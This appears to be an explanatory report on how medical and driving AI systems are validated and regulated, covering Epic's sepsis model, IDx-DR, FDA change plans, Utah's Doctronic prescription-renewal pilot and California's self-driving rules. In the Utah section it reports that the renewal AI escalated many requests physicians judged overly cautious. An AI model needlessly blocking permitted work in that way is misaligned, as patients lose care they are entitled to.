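Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a different type of model, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, February 2026) was the first multicentre test by outside researchers and covered 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The researchers set the alert cut-off at each site so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

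| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to trigger an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out because no reliable score was available in time | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The second version did better than the first at every site, but the right cut-off varied so much that one hospital could not safely copy another's. The real detection rate is lower after accounting for the last row, because the model gives no reliable score during a patient's first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, catching 60% of the remaining 69.9% means catching about 42% of all sepsis cases. Staff would also face 21 to 35 alerts for each case that developed within the next 12 hours, unless the hospital silenced repeat alerts.

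The study may overstate the model's performance, because it counted a case as sepsis only if a doctor ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert could prompt those orders and so help create the case it appeared to predict. Sepsis rates did not rise after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect less likely. The researchers would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

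In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 organisations were still using the first, four years after the Michigan study. They may have had good results locally or lacked the staff to switch, but poor results elsewhere did not lead to a general withdrawal.

One example of a device in the 2026 guidance is software that analyses patient information to detect sepsis and sound an alarm. Epic's model seems to fit that description when a hospital uses it for real-time alerts, even though a doctor always makes the final decision. A score that staff could consult when they chose, with no alarm, would be harder to classify.

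### Reading the eye without a doctor

In April 2018, IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, became the first diagnostic AI system that FDA authorised to work without a clinician interpreting the image or the result. It tests for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that causes more than 24,000 Americans to lose vision each year. Doctors can treat the disease best when they find it early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended. With IDx-DR, a primary care office can test for it even when no one there is qualified to read the images.

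The test works as follows:

1. A member of the office staff takes two photographs of each eye.
2. One algorithm checks whether the images are good enough. If they are not, it tells the operator to try again.
3. After three failed attempts, the operator widens the patient's pupils with eye drops and tries up to three more times.
4. A second algorithm looks for signs of damage, such as small haemorrhages, and combines them into one of two results: more than mild retinopathy detected, or not detected.
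5. A patient with a positive result goes to an eye specialist. A patient with a negative result repeats the test in a year.

The software therefore decides which patients see a specialist, who then decides on any treatment. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary appointment. A miss may go unnoticed for at least a year because no one else looks at the photographs. AutoPap created the same risk when it filed a slide as normal, but it could clear at most 25% of slides, and IDx-DR has no such limit.

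### The trial behind the authorisation

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at ten primary care sites between January and July 2017. Existing office staff who had never photographed an eye operated the system after four hours of training. IDx, the software's maker, funded the trial, but an outside firm locked the software beforehand and denied IDx access to the software and the results until the data were final.

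For the reference standard, certified photographers took stereoscopic images that covered more than twice as much of the retina as the software's photographs, along with scans that measured retinal thickness. Three experienced readers in Wisconsin graded the images by majority vote without knowing the software's results. Missing disease that lay outside its own photographs could therefore count as an error for the software. An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity in a laboratory test in which the readers saw only the images that the software analyzed.

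The main analysis covered 819 people:

| | Software: detected | Software: not detected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy | 173 | 25 | 198 |
| Mild or none | 65 | 556 | 621 |

The raw sensitivity was 87.4% and the raw specificity 89.5%. After statistical adjustment, the official figures were 87.2% and 90.7%. The researchers had recruited extra patients with high blood sugar, as planned, to include enough diseased eyes, and the specificity adjustment corrected for this.

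The trial plan set goals of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity, but to succeed, the trial only had to rule out sensitivity below 75% and specificity below 77.5%. Summaries usually mention only the higher thresholds. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity was 81.8% to 91.2%, so the software passed comfortably, but its true sensitivity could have been somewhat below 85%. The interval for specificity was 88.3% to 92.7%, entirely above the goal.

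The software did best on the most serious disease. It flagged all 16 people with proliferative retinopathy, the advanced stage in which fragile new blood vessels grow. It also flagged 47 of the 51 people whose photographs or scans indicated that their sight was in danger, so most of its 25 misses were less advanced cases, for which a year's delay is likely to do less harm.

How well the software protects patients depends partly on what the office does when the software cannot judge an image. This happened with 33 of the 852 people whom the Wisconsin readers had graded, and 10 of the 33 had more than mild retinopathy. If an office sends all 33 to a specialist, 183 of the 208 people with more than mild retinopathy (88%) are referred, but the false-alarm rate rises from 10.5% to 13.7%. If the office does nothing for the 33, only 173 of the 208 (83%) are referred.

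Another 40 people had no completed grading from Wisconsin. When Abràmoff and colleagues assumed that the software was wrong about all of them, its sensitivity fell to 80.7% and its specificity to 89.8%. Both figures were still high enough for the trial to succeed.

Unlike the trials of AutoPap and MASAI, this trial had no group in which people did the job the usual way. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly found 33%, 34% or 73% of such disease. Those studies involved other patients, so they can't show that the software is better than a specialist. The comparison also matters less for the many people who would otherwise have had no examination.

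### A narrow scope, and who pays for mistakes

The FDA authorised IDx-DR for adults aged 22 or older who have diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The trial excluded people with persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters, and anyone with a history of retinal surgery or laser treatment. People with symptoms like these need an eye doctor whatever the software's result.

A negative result also doesn't mean that the eye is healthy. Eleven people in the trial had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software flagged only five of them. It also flagged 13 of 26 people with deposits or thinning that can indicate macular degeneration. The software was not meant to find these diseases, and the trial was not designed to test for them. But an eye specialist might well have noticed the signs, so a patient who treats the test as a substitute for a full examination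 could have a disease go undetected.

*Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review, reports that the manufacturer accepts contractual liability in place of the clinician and calls this arrangement exceptional. The arrangement makes sense because a family doctor who can't read a retinal image can't catch the software's mistakes. It also gives the manufacturer a financial reason to keep the miss rate low and to discourage use outside the authorised scope. But a contract between the manufacturer and a clinic would not by itself stop a patient from suing the doctor, and the protection it offers is limited to what the manufacturer can pay.

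### Approving updates in advance

A new camera or more training can change a classifier's error rates. A device maker must ordinarily go back to FDA before selling a version with changes that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. The maker of IDx-DR, now called Digital Diagnostics, ran a new study at eight primary care sites in 2023 to test an updated version with a cheaper handheld camera. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* explains that the new camera takes one image of each eye instead of two, covers less of the retina and has less contrast. The 2017 trial could not show how well the software would work with such images.

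A predetermined change control plan lets FDA approve certain changes before the maker has made them. Congress wrote this option into law in December 2022, and FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. The maker submits the plan with its application for the device. It has three parts:

- A description of the planned changes, such as retraining the software to accept images from a second camera.
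- A protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each new version, including the results it must achieve.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and of how the protocol will control the risks.

Under the plan, the maker can release a new version without another application only if it passes the agreed tests. FDA can also require the maker to notify the agency if the device doesn't work as intended under the plan.

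These plans are most useful when the tests are strict. The maker should test each version on new cases, because reusing the same test images may lead it to tune the software to them. Each version should also perform at least as well as the one FDA originally authorised, not just the previous one.

A plan can cover improvements to a device but not a change in its intended use, so a maker would need a new application to turn a program that marks images for a doctor into one that reads them alone. The maker of an exempt program doesn't need a plan and can replace the whole model without asking FDA, as long as the program still meets the four criteria.

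### What FDA learns after release

Once a device is on sale, FDA relies heavily on reports of harm. A manufacturer generally has 30 days to report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to. It must also report malfunctions that would likely cause such harm if they happened again. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries, but doctors' offices, which IDx-DR was designed for, do not have to.

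This system works better for a broken pump than for a classifier that misses disease. A patient with a false negative may have no symptoms for years. By then, the patient may have changed doctors, and nobody may connect the loss of vision with an old photograph. Even if someone reports it, one miss is weak evidence about the miss rate, because the software missed about one in eight people with the disease in the trial that led to its authorisation.

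In draft guidance from January 2025, FDA recommended that makers of AI-enabled devices plan how they will monitor performance after release and respond to drift. In September 2025, it asked the public how to measure the performance of such devices in everyday use and what should prompt a closer look. Neither document requires a company to measure its device's miss rate. FDA can order follow-up studies of some devices but does not do so for every classifier.

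Auditors could check IDx-DR by recalling a sample of patients with negative results and taking the full set of images used in the trial. At the trial's rates, about 43 of every 1,000 such patients would have more than mild retinopathy. If the software's sensitivity had fallen to 75%, the number would be about 82, so an audit of 1,000 patients could easily detect the decline. The audit would cost far more than the original test, and most of the patients would be returning for an examination they did not need. The auditors would also have to estimate how common retinopathy is among the clinic's patients, because the expected number depends on it.

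Hospitals that use exempt software have to organise these checks themselves. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend that every hospital test the sepsis model on its own patients, but note that health systems commonly install such tools without doing so.

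## How Utah ties AI prescription renewals to agreement with physicians

A patient who takes the same medicine for years needs a clinician's permission each time the prescription runs out of refills. In January 2026, Utah launched the first state-approved programme in the United States that lets an AI system take part in this decision (Utah Department of Commerce, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026). The system is a chatbot run by the company Doctronic and backed by the company's own telehealth doctors. Physicians check the AI's recommendations at first, and the AI may later renew prescriptions by itself if its recommendations match theirs often enough.

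Utah compares the AI with the physicians who review its work and also treats their decisions as the correct answers. Every disagreement counts against the AI, even when the AI is right, so the test cannot show that the AI is better than the physicians. The trial of IDx-DR instead scored the software against expert readers who had better images than the software did.

### What the state waived

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The Office can sign a "regulatory mitigation agreement", which lets a company test an AI product that a state rule would otherwise forbid. The agency that regulates the field, which for medicine is the Division of Professional Licensing, must also sign.

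The contract with Doctronic is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. For 12 months, the Division will not penalise Doctronic for letting its software authorise renewals. Nor will it penalise the physician whose name appears on a prescription for relying on the software without dealing with the patient. Patients keep their right to sue, and federal law still applies, including FDA's rules on medical devices. Doctronic's executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought FDA's permission, according to Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*

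The scope is about 190 common drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The AI may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. A request goes through these steps:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software reads the drug and dose, then checks them against Surescripts, a national database of prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, a physician takes over.
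3. The chatbot asks how well the medicine is working and whether the patient has side effects, allergies, new illnesses or other medicines.
4. The AI either recommends renewal or escalates the request to a physician. The patient can also ask for a physician at any point.
5. In the first phase, a physician reviews each recommended renewal before the pharmacy receives it. In later phases the AI sends it directly, and the pharmacist can refer it back to a physician.

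A miss here is a renewal that the patient should not have received, and a false alarm is an unnecessary escalation.

### The phases, and the missing numbers

Utah signed a similar agreement with Legion Health in April 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026). Legion's AI renews only maintenance psychiatric drugs, excluding benzodiazepines and antipsychotics. It must refer the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. The Utah Department of Commerce's summary of the agreement gives an explicit threshold for each of the first two phases. Doctronic's agreement has the same three-phase structure but no thresholds.

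| | Doctronic | Legion Health |
|---|---|---|
| Phase one: physicians review renewals before the pharmacy gets them | First 250 patients as signed; now 250 prescriptions in each medication group | First 250 requests |
| Agreement needed | No number | Over 98% |
| Phase two: physicians review every decision afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests |
| Agreement needed | No number | Over 99% |
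| Phase three: physicians review a sample each month | 5–10% of renewals | Random sample |

Part 3C of Doctronic's proposal, which forms part of its agreement, lists three "benchmarks" for phase one: the share of requests the AI approves, the rate at which physicians agree with it, and the share of prescriptions that reach the pharmacy successfully. Phase two adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, and phase three adds customer satisfaction and speed. The list only names these measurements. It doesn't even specify whether a high approval rate is good, and a company that treated that rate as a target would have a reason to approve more requests.

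The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that a tool ordinarily has to reach a numeric rate of agreement with physicians before it moves to lighter monitoring, and that missing a benchmark "stops the advance". A company may propose its own benchmarks, but the Office and the licensing agency must approve them, and they appear in the published agreement. Doctronic's published agreement does not include a rate of agreement with physicians.

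Sources also differ on what the 250 counts. The signed agreement refers to the first 250 patients. According to the FAQ, the Office originally let the pilot advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but now requires 250 filled prescriptions in each medication group before that group can advance, still subject to the Office's approval. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026), a law firm's notice from January 14, already described the rule as 250 in each drug class.

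The change is an improvement. 250 prescriptions spread over 190 drugs is fewer than two per drug, and blood thinners could have advanced because of good results with allergy tablets. But counting prescriptions gives weaker evidence than counting patients, because two renewals for the same person share the same medical history and interview. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle reports that many patients come back almost immediately for a second or third prescription.

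Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases in phase two. But the signed agreement requires physicians to review every decision for the next 1,000 patients, and the FAQ lists no amendment to this requirement. The 10% figure probably comes from phase three, where it is the upper end of the range.

### The first five months

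In May 2026, the Office published results from the first five months of phase one. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget. A second physician then reviewed these cases. At least one of the two physicians considered renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the AI recommended it.

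The AI escalated the other 28% of requests. Physicians agreed with 69% of the escalations and judged 31% overly cautious. For 1,000 requests, these percentages give roughly the following counts:

| | First physician agreed | First physician disagreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| AI escalated | 193 | 87 | 280 |
| Total | 848 | 152 | 1,000 |

The AI and the first physician therefore agreed about 85% of the time, which is lower than the headline figures of 91% and 97%. If "overly cautious" means that the physician would have renewed the prescription, physicians would have renewed about 742 of the 1,000, and a program that approved everything would have agreed with them 74% of the time. The AI did about 11 percentage points better than that, a smaller margin than either headline figure would give.

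The Office welcomed the overcaution in a new system and wrote that it wasn't rushing to reduce it. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more medicines. The tuned system would probably also approve more renewals that physicians would question, and the 250 cases physicians reviewed under the old setting would be poor evidence of how it performs.

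### Should 91% or 97% count?

The second review can reasonably be defended, because a physician who asks for another blood test hasn't shown that renewal is dangerous, and a colleague might consider the test unnecessary. Second physicians sided with the AI on about 43 of the 65 objections in the table. Without a second opinion, a few unusually cautious reviewers could hold back a good system.

But the second physician saw only the cases in which the first had objected, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. Suppose physicians object to 30% of renewals at random, whatever the AI recommends. Agreement after the first review is then 70%. The second physician also objects in 30% of the disputed cases, or 9% of all cases, so the reported agreement rises to 91% regardless of how good the AI's judgment is.

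A fairer procedure would also send a random sample of the renewals that the first physician accepted to a second physician, who would not know the first verdict. The second physician would object to some of them too, and the results would show how often physicians agree with one another, which is a useful benchmark for the AI. The Office reports in *Healthcare AI*, a set of State of Utah slides for the medical board, that clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That is encouraging, but if physicians often disagree about when to order a test, an AI can match them without being very reliable.

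A threshold for agreement with "a licensed physician", like the one in Legion's phase one, most naturally refers to the first review, so the 91% figure should be compared with it. The 97% figure could be used only if the state had set the threshold for a two-physician procedure. Neither figure would meet Legion's standard of over 98%.

Doctronic's agreement doesn't settle which figure to use, because it defines the concordance rate only as agreement between the AI and physician review and doesn't mention a second opinion. The Office told the medical board in April that further review would follow each disagreement, but it gave no rule for how the outcome would affect the score. It then published both figures in May. The Marginal Revolution blog post *Doc in a Box* (2026) cited only the 97% and judged that the review "looks very reasonable".

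### What 250 cases can establish

Suppose Legion's physicians disagree with the AI in 5 of its first 250 cases. Agreement is then exactly 98%, and Legion would have passed with 4 disagreements. The 95% confidence interval for the true disagreement rate runs from about 0.7% to 4.6%, so the AI could disagree with physicians more than twice as often as in this sample. Even with 4 disagreements, the true rate could be about 4%.

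To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 2%, the pilot could have at most one disagreement. If the true rate were exactly 2%, the chance of getting one or none in 250 cases would be

0.98^250 + 250 × 0.02 × 0.98^249 ≈ 0.039

which is below 5%. The chance of two or fewer is about 12%, so two disagreements would be too many. (This is a one-sided test, because only a high disagreement rate matters here.)

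Under Legion's actual rule, an AI with a true disagreement rate of 3% would pass about one time in eight, and one with a true rate of 1% would fail about one time in nine. Allowing only one disagreement would stop most bad systems, but an AI with a true rate of 1% would then fail 71% of the time. A larger sample would reduce both kinds of mistake.

Phase two provides that larger sample, but only after the AI has begun sending prescriptions without prior approval. Over 99% agreement in 1,000 cases allows 9 disagreements, and the true disagreement rate could then be about 1.7%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would require 4 or fewer disagreements. Doctronic's per-group rule has the same weakness as Legion's first phase, since each group advances based on its own 250 prescriptions.

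### Why agreement is not safety

The reviewing physicians mostly judge the information that the AI collected. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that Surescripts records what pharmacies dispensed but lacks much of a patient's full health record, such as kidney function, blood pressure and new diagnoses. If a patient doesn't mention a recent diagnosis of kidney disease, the AI may recommend renewal and the physician may agree. The case would then count as a success, even if the patient's own doctor would have stopped the medicine.

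In the first five months, Doctronic's own physicians reviewed recommendations that the AI had already made. Loyalty to the company or automation bias could have made them more likely to agree with the AI. A better test would have independent physicians decide some requests before seeing the AI's recommendation. The Office has begun an independent evaluation.

An agreement rate also gives every disagreement the same weight, even though renewing a blood thinner for someone with a bleeding ulcer could kill them and renewing a vitamin without a blood test matters little. Doctronic partly addressed this by rating each disagreement on a published scale of medical risk. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported that no disagreement had rated above "minor-to-moderate risk" and that nobody had reported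 a serious safety incident.

Even a much longer clean record would be weak evidence about rare harms. By the rule of three, 1,250 renewals without a serious injury are compatible with a true rate as high as about 1 in 420. If the rate were 1 in 2,000, there would more likely than not be no serious injuries in 1,250 renewals, but about 50 in 100,000.

Monthly sampling in phase three wouldn't find such cases quickly. Suppose the AI issues 2,000 renewals a month and 4 of them are dangerous. A random 5% sample has an 81% chance of missing all four. A larger or better-targeted audit, such as one covering every blood thinner renewal, would be more useful.

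Patient outcomes would be better evidence than physicians' verdicts, but they are hard to collect. Doctronic must report any adverse outcome it becomes aware of, but it may never hear about a patient who goes to hospital six weeks later. The state could compare hospital visits among Doctronic's patients with those of similar patients who renewed in the usual way, or randomise patients between the two. Such a comparison would also include harm from unnecessary refusals. The Office cites an estimate that patients' failure to take their medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting prescriptions. If the AI reduced gaps in treatment, it could save more people than it harmed, but the Office's update reported no robust evidence of benefits yet.

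A high agreement rate on ordinary requests also doesn't show how the system handles people who try to deceive it. The Office reports that an outside red team, hired to look for weaknesses, found potential vulnerabilities under adversarial use. It judged that the pilot's safeguards make harm to typical users much less likely, and that hard limits prevent the system from dispensing controlled substances.

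### The medical board asks for a suspension

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state in a letter to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately, pending further discussion. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it. They complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They also objected on clinical grounds that a renewal is a new medical decision, since the patient may have developed side effects, started an interacting drug or stopped benefiting from the medicine. The board's chair, the family physician Alan Smith, told Perrone that patients' circumstances have often changed after six months, and gave blood thinners as an example of the danger.

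The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal. They promised that phase two would begin only after phase one had been consistently safe, and invited the board to review the data. They also pointed out that the board was supposed to make such recommendations in public meetings.

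The reply was a good answer to the claim that patients were in immediate danger, but a weaker one to the board's main concern, because phase one is meant to justify removing the physician's prior approval. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch. Doctronic's proposal had instead relied on a company study of 500 urgent-care consultations. The AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of them, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. The study didn't test whether the AI could detect when a long-term medicine had become unsuitable.

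In its memorandum of May 6, the Office addressed the board's concerns in more detail. It considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's health record or arrange a free telehealth visit. It instead recommended encouraging these steps and recording why patients declined, because a strict requirement would exclude many people without a regular doctor. The Office noted that ordinary renewals often get little attention too. A covering clinician may work through a queue of requests, and a Utah pharmacist can dispense an emergency 30-day refill from the pharmacy's records alone.

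Those points about the comparator are fair, but the Office conceded that a full record matters most in long-term illness. It also based its case for the lenient option partly on physicians reviewing every renewal in phase one, a protection that ends with that phase. The memorandum also relied on the drug list excluding medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, yet it proposed laboratory tests for several drugs still on the list.

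The Office proposed that patients taking the blood thinners apixaban or rivaroxaban, or the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel, answer questions about bleeding, interacting medicines and planned surgery before each refill. Any "yes" would send the patient to a physician. The first refill would last only 30 days, and a physician would have to see the patient at around day 90. The Office also proposed banning automatic renewal of short steroid courses and removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list of renewable drugs. According to the FAQ, flecainide and butalbital, a headache medicine, have since come off the list.

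The Office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It proposed that Doctronic drop the disclaimer and not apply the cap to renewals. Companies in the programme may no longer broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and they must either carry insurance that covers the AI or self-insure.

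### Ending a pilot, and the October expansion

Section 10 of the Doctronic agreement lets either the Office or the company end the pilot at any time and for any reason. If Doctronic breaks its obligations, the Office can also demand a plan to fix the problem and cancel the agreement if the plan is inadequate. The state can therefore return decisions to physicians, but it has not committed to doing so after any particular result. If the AI's agreement with physicians fell to 85% in phase three, officials would have to decide then whether that was bad enough to act, with patients already relying on the service and the company arguing for more time.

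Utah expanded the programme in October 2026. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) describes pilots in which August AI joins Doctronic and Legion in renewing prescriptions, Nolla Health handles acne care, and Expect Fitness handles postpartum physical therapy. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health have also signed on.

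The acne pilot goes further than the renewal pilots because Nolla's AI can diagnose a patient and start a treatment. It covers only adults with mild to moderate acne and only low-risk medicines that patients apply to the skin. In the first stage, two independent physicians must approve every prescription before the pharmacy receives it, although TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) describes the AI as prescribing without direct human oversight.

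Under the FAQ's rule for promoting this kind of pilot, physicians and the AI must agree at least 95% of the time across hundreds of cases, and the AI must never miss a "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that requires it to block the request or call a human. The separate rule for hard stops is sensible, because one missed pregnancy would barely change an agreement rate. The 95% threshold is harder to interpret with two reviewers. If each physician independently agrees with the AI 97.5% of the time, both agree in about 95% of cases, but at least one agrees in more than 99.9%. The choice between 91% and 97% in Doctronic's results could therefore arise again.

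In these pilots, a company must also report a severe adverse event, a data breach or a critical system failure within 24 hours, and the AI then stops acting alone while physicians go back to reviewing every case. This works only if someone notices the event and connects it with the AI. The amendments the FAQ lists for Doctronic, whose AI can renew blood thinners, don't include a similar rule. According to Fierce Healthcare, Doctronic was still in phase one seven months after its launch. Its original term ran until October 2026. The FAQ describes any extension as the Office's decision but doesn't record whether the Office has made it.

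## Why California stopped counting self-driving car disengagements

Utah scores its prescription AI by how often physicians disagree with it. California began collecting a similar number for self-driving cars in 2014. Each year, companies with testing permits reported their disengagements and miles to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) gives the legal definition of a disengagement, which was a switch out of autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take control immediately.

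Journalists ranked companies by miles driven per disengagement, a figure available for every company testing in the state. The DMV discouraged this, and its *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) describes the reports as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

### What the number measured

Each company had to decide which takeovers to report. Under the legal definition, a takeover counted only if the technology had failed or safety required it. But California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the 2026 rules, describes the old requirement as covering any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions". A company using the broader reading would report more disengagements than one using the narrower reading, even if their cars drove identically.

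Companies also chose where to test. Suppose Firm A's cars average 2,000 miles between disengagements downtown and 20,000 in the suburbs, while Firm B's cars average half as many in each place. Both firms drive 100,000 miles, but Firm A drives mostly downtown and Firm B mostly in the suburbs.

| | Downtown miles | Suburban miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A, own routes | 80,000 | 20,000 | 41 | 2,439 |
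| Firm B, own routes | 20,000 | 80,000 | 28 | 3,571 |
| Firm A, Firm B's routes | 20,000 | 80,000 | 14 | 7,143 |
| Firm B, Firm A's routes | 80,000 | 20,000 | 82 | 1,220 |

Firm B ranks first even though its cars do worse on both kinds of road. If the firms swapped routes, Firm A would lead by almost six to one. A company could therefore improve its ranking by moving its tests to easy roads, where it would also learn less.

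Cautious test drivers lowered the score too. If Firm A told its drivers to take over whenever they felt unsure, its disengagements might double with no change in the software. Telling them to wait longer would improve the score and make the tests more dangerous.

A count of takeovers also doesn't show which ones prevented a collision. Waymo, a robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, uses simulation to estimate this. Its engineers simulate what would have happened if the software had stayed in control, including how other road users would have reacted, and estimate whether there would have been a collision and how severe it would have been. Waymo (2020) acknowledged that such models of human behaviour are uncertain. Even so, a rough estimate of the crashes drivers prevented is more useful than a count of all their takeovers.

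Once a company removes the driver, nobody in the car can take over. The definition of a disengagement also covered driverless cars whose technology had to be switched off for safety, but a driverless car in trouble often just stops in the road instead. Companies also had to report disengagements only under testing permits, not under the deployment permits they need for commercial service, so the state lost this measure just as software took over the driving. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly, and did not have to report disengagements for any of the miles it drove under its deployment permit.

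### The last reports and what replaced them

The last disengagement reports covered more than 9 million test miles between December 1, 2024 and November 30, 2025, of which 4.19 million were driverless. On April 28, 2026, the DMV adopted new rules that ended the reports, saying they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Commenters on the draft rules had complained about the burden of reporting routine takeovers. The change was convenient for the companies, but the DMV's reason was still good.

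Companies now report three other kinds of event:

- **System failures.** These are malfunctions that prevent the car from reliably doing its part of the driving. During testing, the company reports each case in which the driver takes over because of one.
- **Immobilisations.** A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, on the spot or remotely. The company reports how long the car was stopped, and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on rail tracks.
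- **Hard braking.** A test car loses at least 3 metres per second of speed (about 7 miles per hour) while slowing by more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. This counts only on roads with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more.

They must also report their total miles, which lets the DMV turn these counts into rates, and they must report crashes under every type of permit.

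The immobilisation reports replace much of the information that was lost when cars began operating without a human driver. Before, the DMV learned of stranded cars only from news stories and social media. In December 2025, for example, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic signals, and Waymo cars stopped in the road.

Hard braking has a fixed physical threshold, so it leaves less to a company's judgment. It is also relevant to rear-end collisions, which made up 58% of the self-driving car crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022, according to a study cited by the California State Assembly. But braking hard is sometimes correct, such as when a child runs into the road, and the speed-limit condition excludes many city streets.

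The definition of a system failure is less satisfactory. If the software misjudges where a cyclist is going and the test driver takes over, it is unclear whether this counts as a malfunction when every part of the car is working as designed. For a learned system, such misjudgments may be the most important errors to count, and the old reports should have included them.

### A written argument for safety

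To get a permit, a manufacturer must now describe its safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough. One part might claim that the car yields to pedestrians. Narrower claims, such as that the car detects pedestrians at night, would support that claim, and test results would support each narrower claim. This structure helps a reviewer find claims with weak evidence or none.

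According to the law firm blog Inside Global Tech, the safety case must address at least 14 safety areas, and the DMV will evaluate it and may bring in outside experts. The manufacturer must explain how its evidence supports the case, but doesn't have to submit all of that evidence. It also chooses which engineering standards to apply, because the DMV found that no single standard covers self-driving systems.

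Before the DMV allows commercial service, it must be satisfied that the car poses no "unreasonable risk". The rules don't define that term, so they set neither a comparator nor a margin. Two reviewers could read the same safety case and disagree about whether the car must match an average driver, a sober one or an ideal one. This makes the DMV's expertise very important, since a company will usually know far more about its system than the reviewer does.

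A company must also apply again when it makes any of seven kinds of change, such as operating on different days or changing the level of automation. It must then meet further mileage and safety-case requirements.

### What 50,000 miles can show

California now requires companies to move through the permits in stages, which the earlier rules did not. A manufacturer of light vehicles must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply for commercial deployment, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). For vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds, the requirement is 500,000 miles with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one.

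These distances are tiny beside the number needed to measure deaths. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, with a little less rounding, the answer at 95% confidence is

n = −ln(0.05) / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

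A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. After 50,000 miles without a death, the upper limit on the death rate is 3/50,000 per mile, or about 6,000 deaths per 100 million miles, which is roughly 5,500 times the human rate. After 500,000 miles without a death, the limit is still about 550 times the human rate.

The DMV almost certainly didn't intend the mileage requirement to measure deaths, but 50,000 miles is also too few to measure the rate of ordinary crashes. Smart Cities Dive reports that human drivers in four cities were involved in 4.06 police-reportable crashes per million miles. At that rate, a person would have an 82% chance of driving 50,000 miles without a crash. A car that crashed five times as often would still have a 36% chance. During the first phase, the safety driver also prevents some crashes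 that the software would have had alone.

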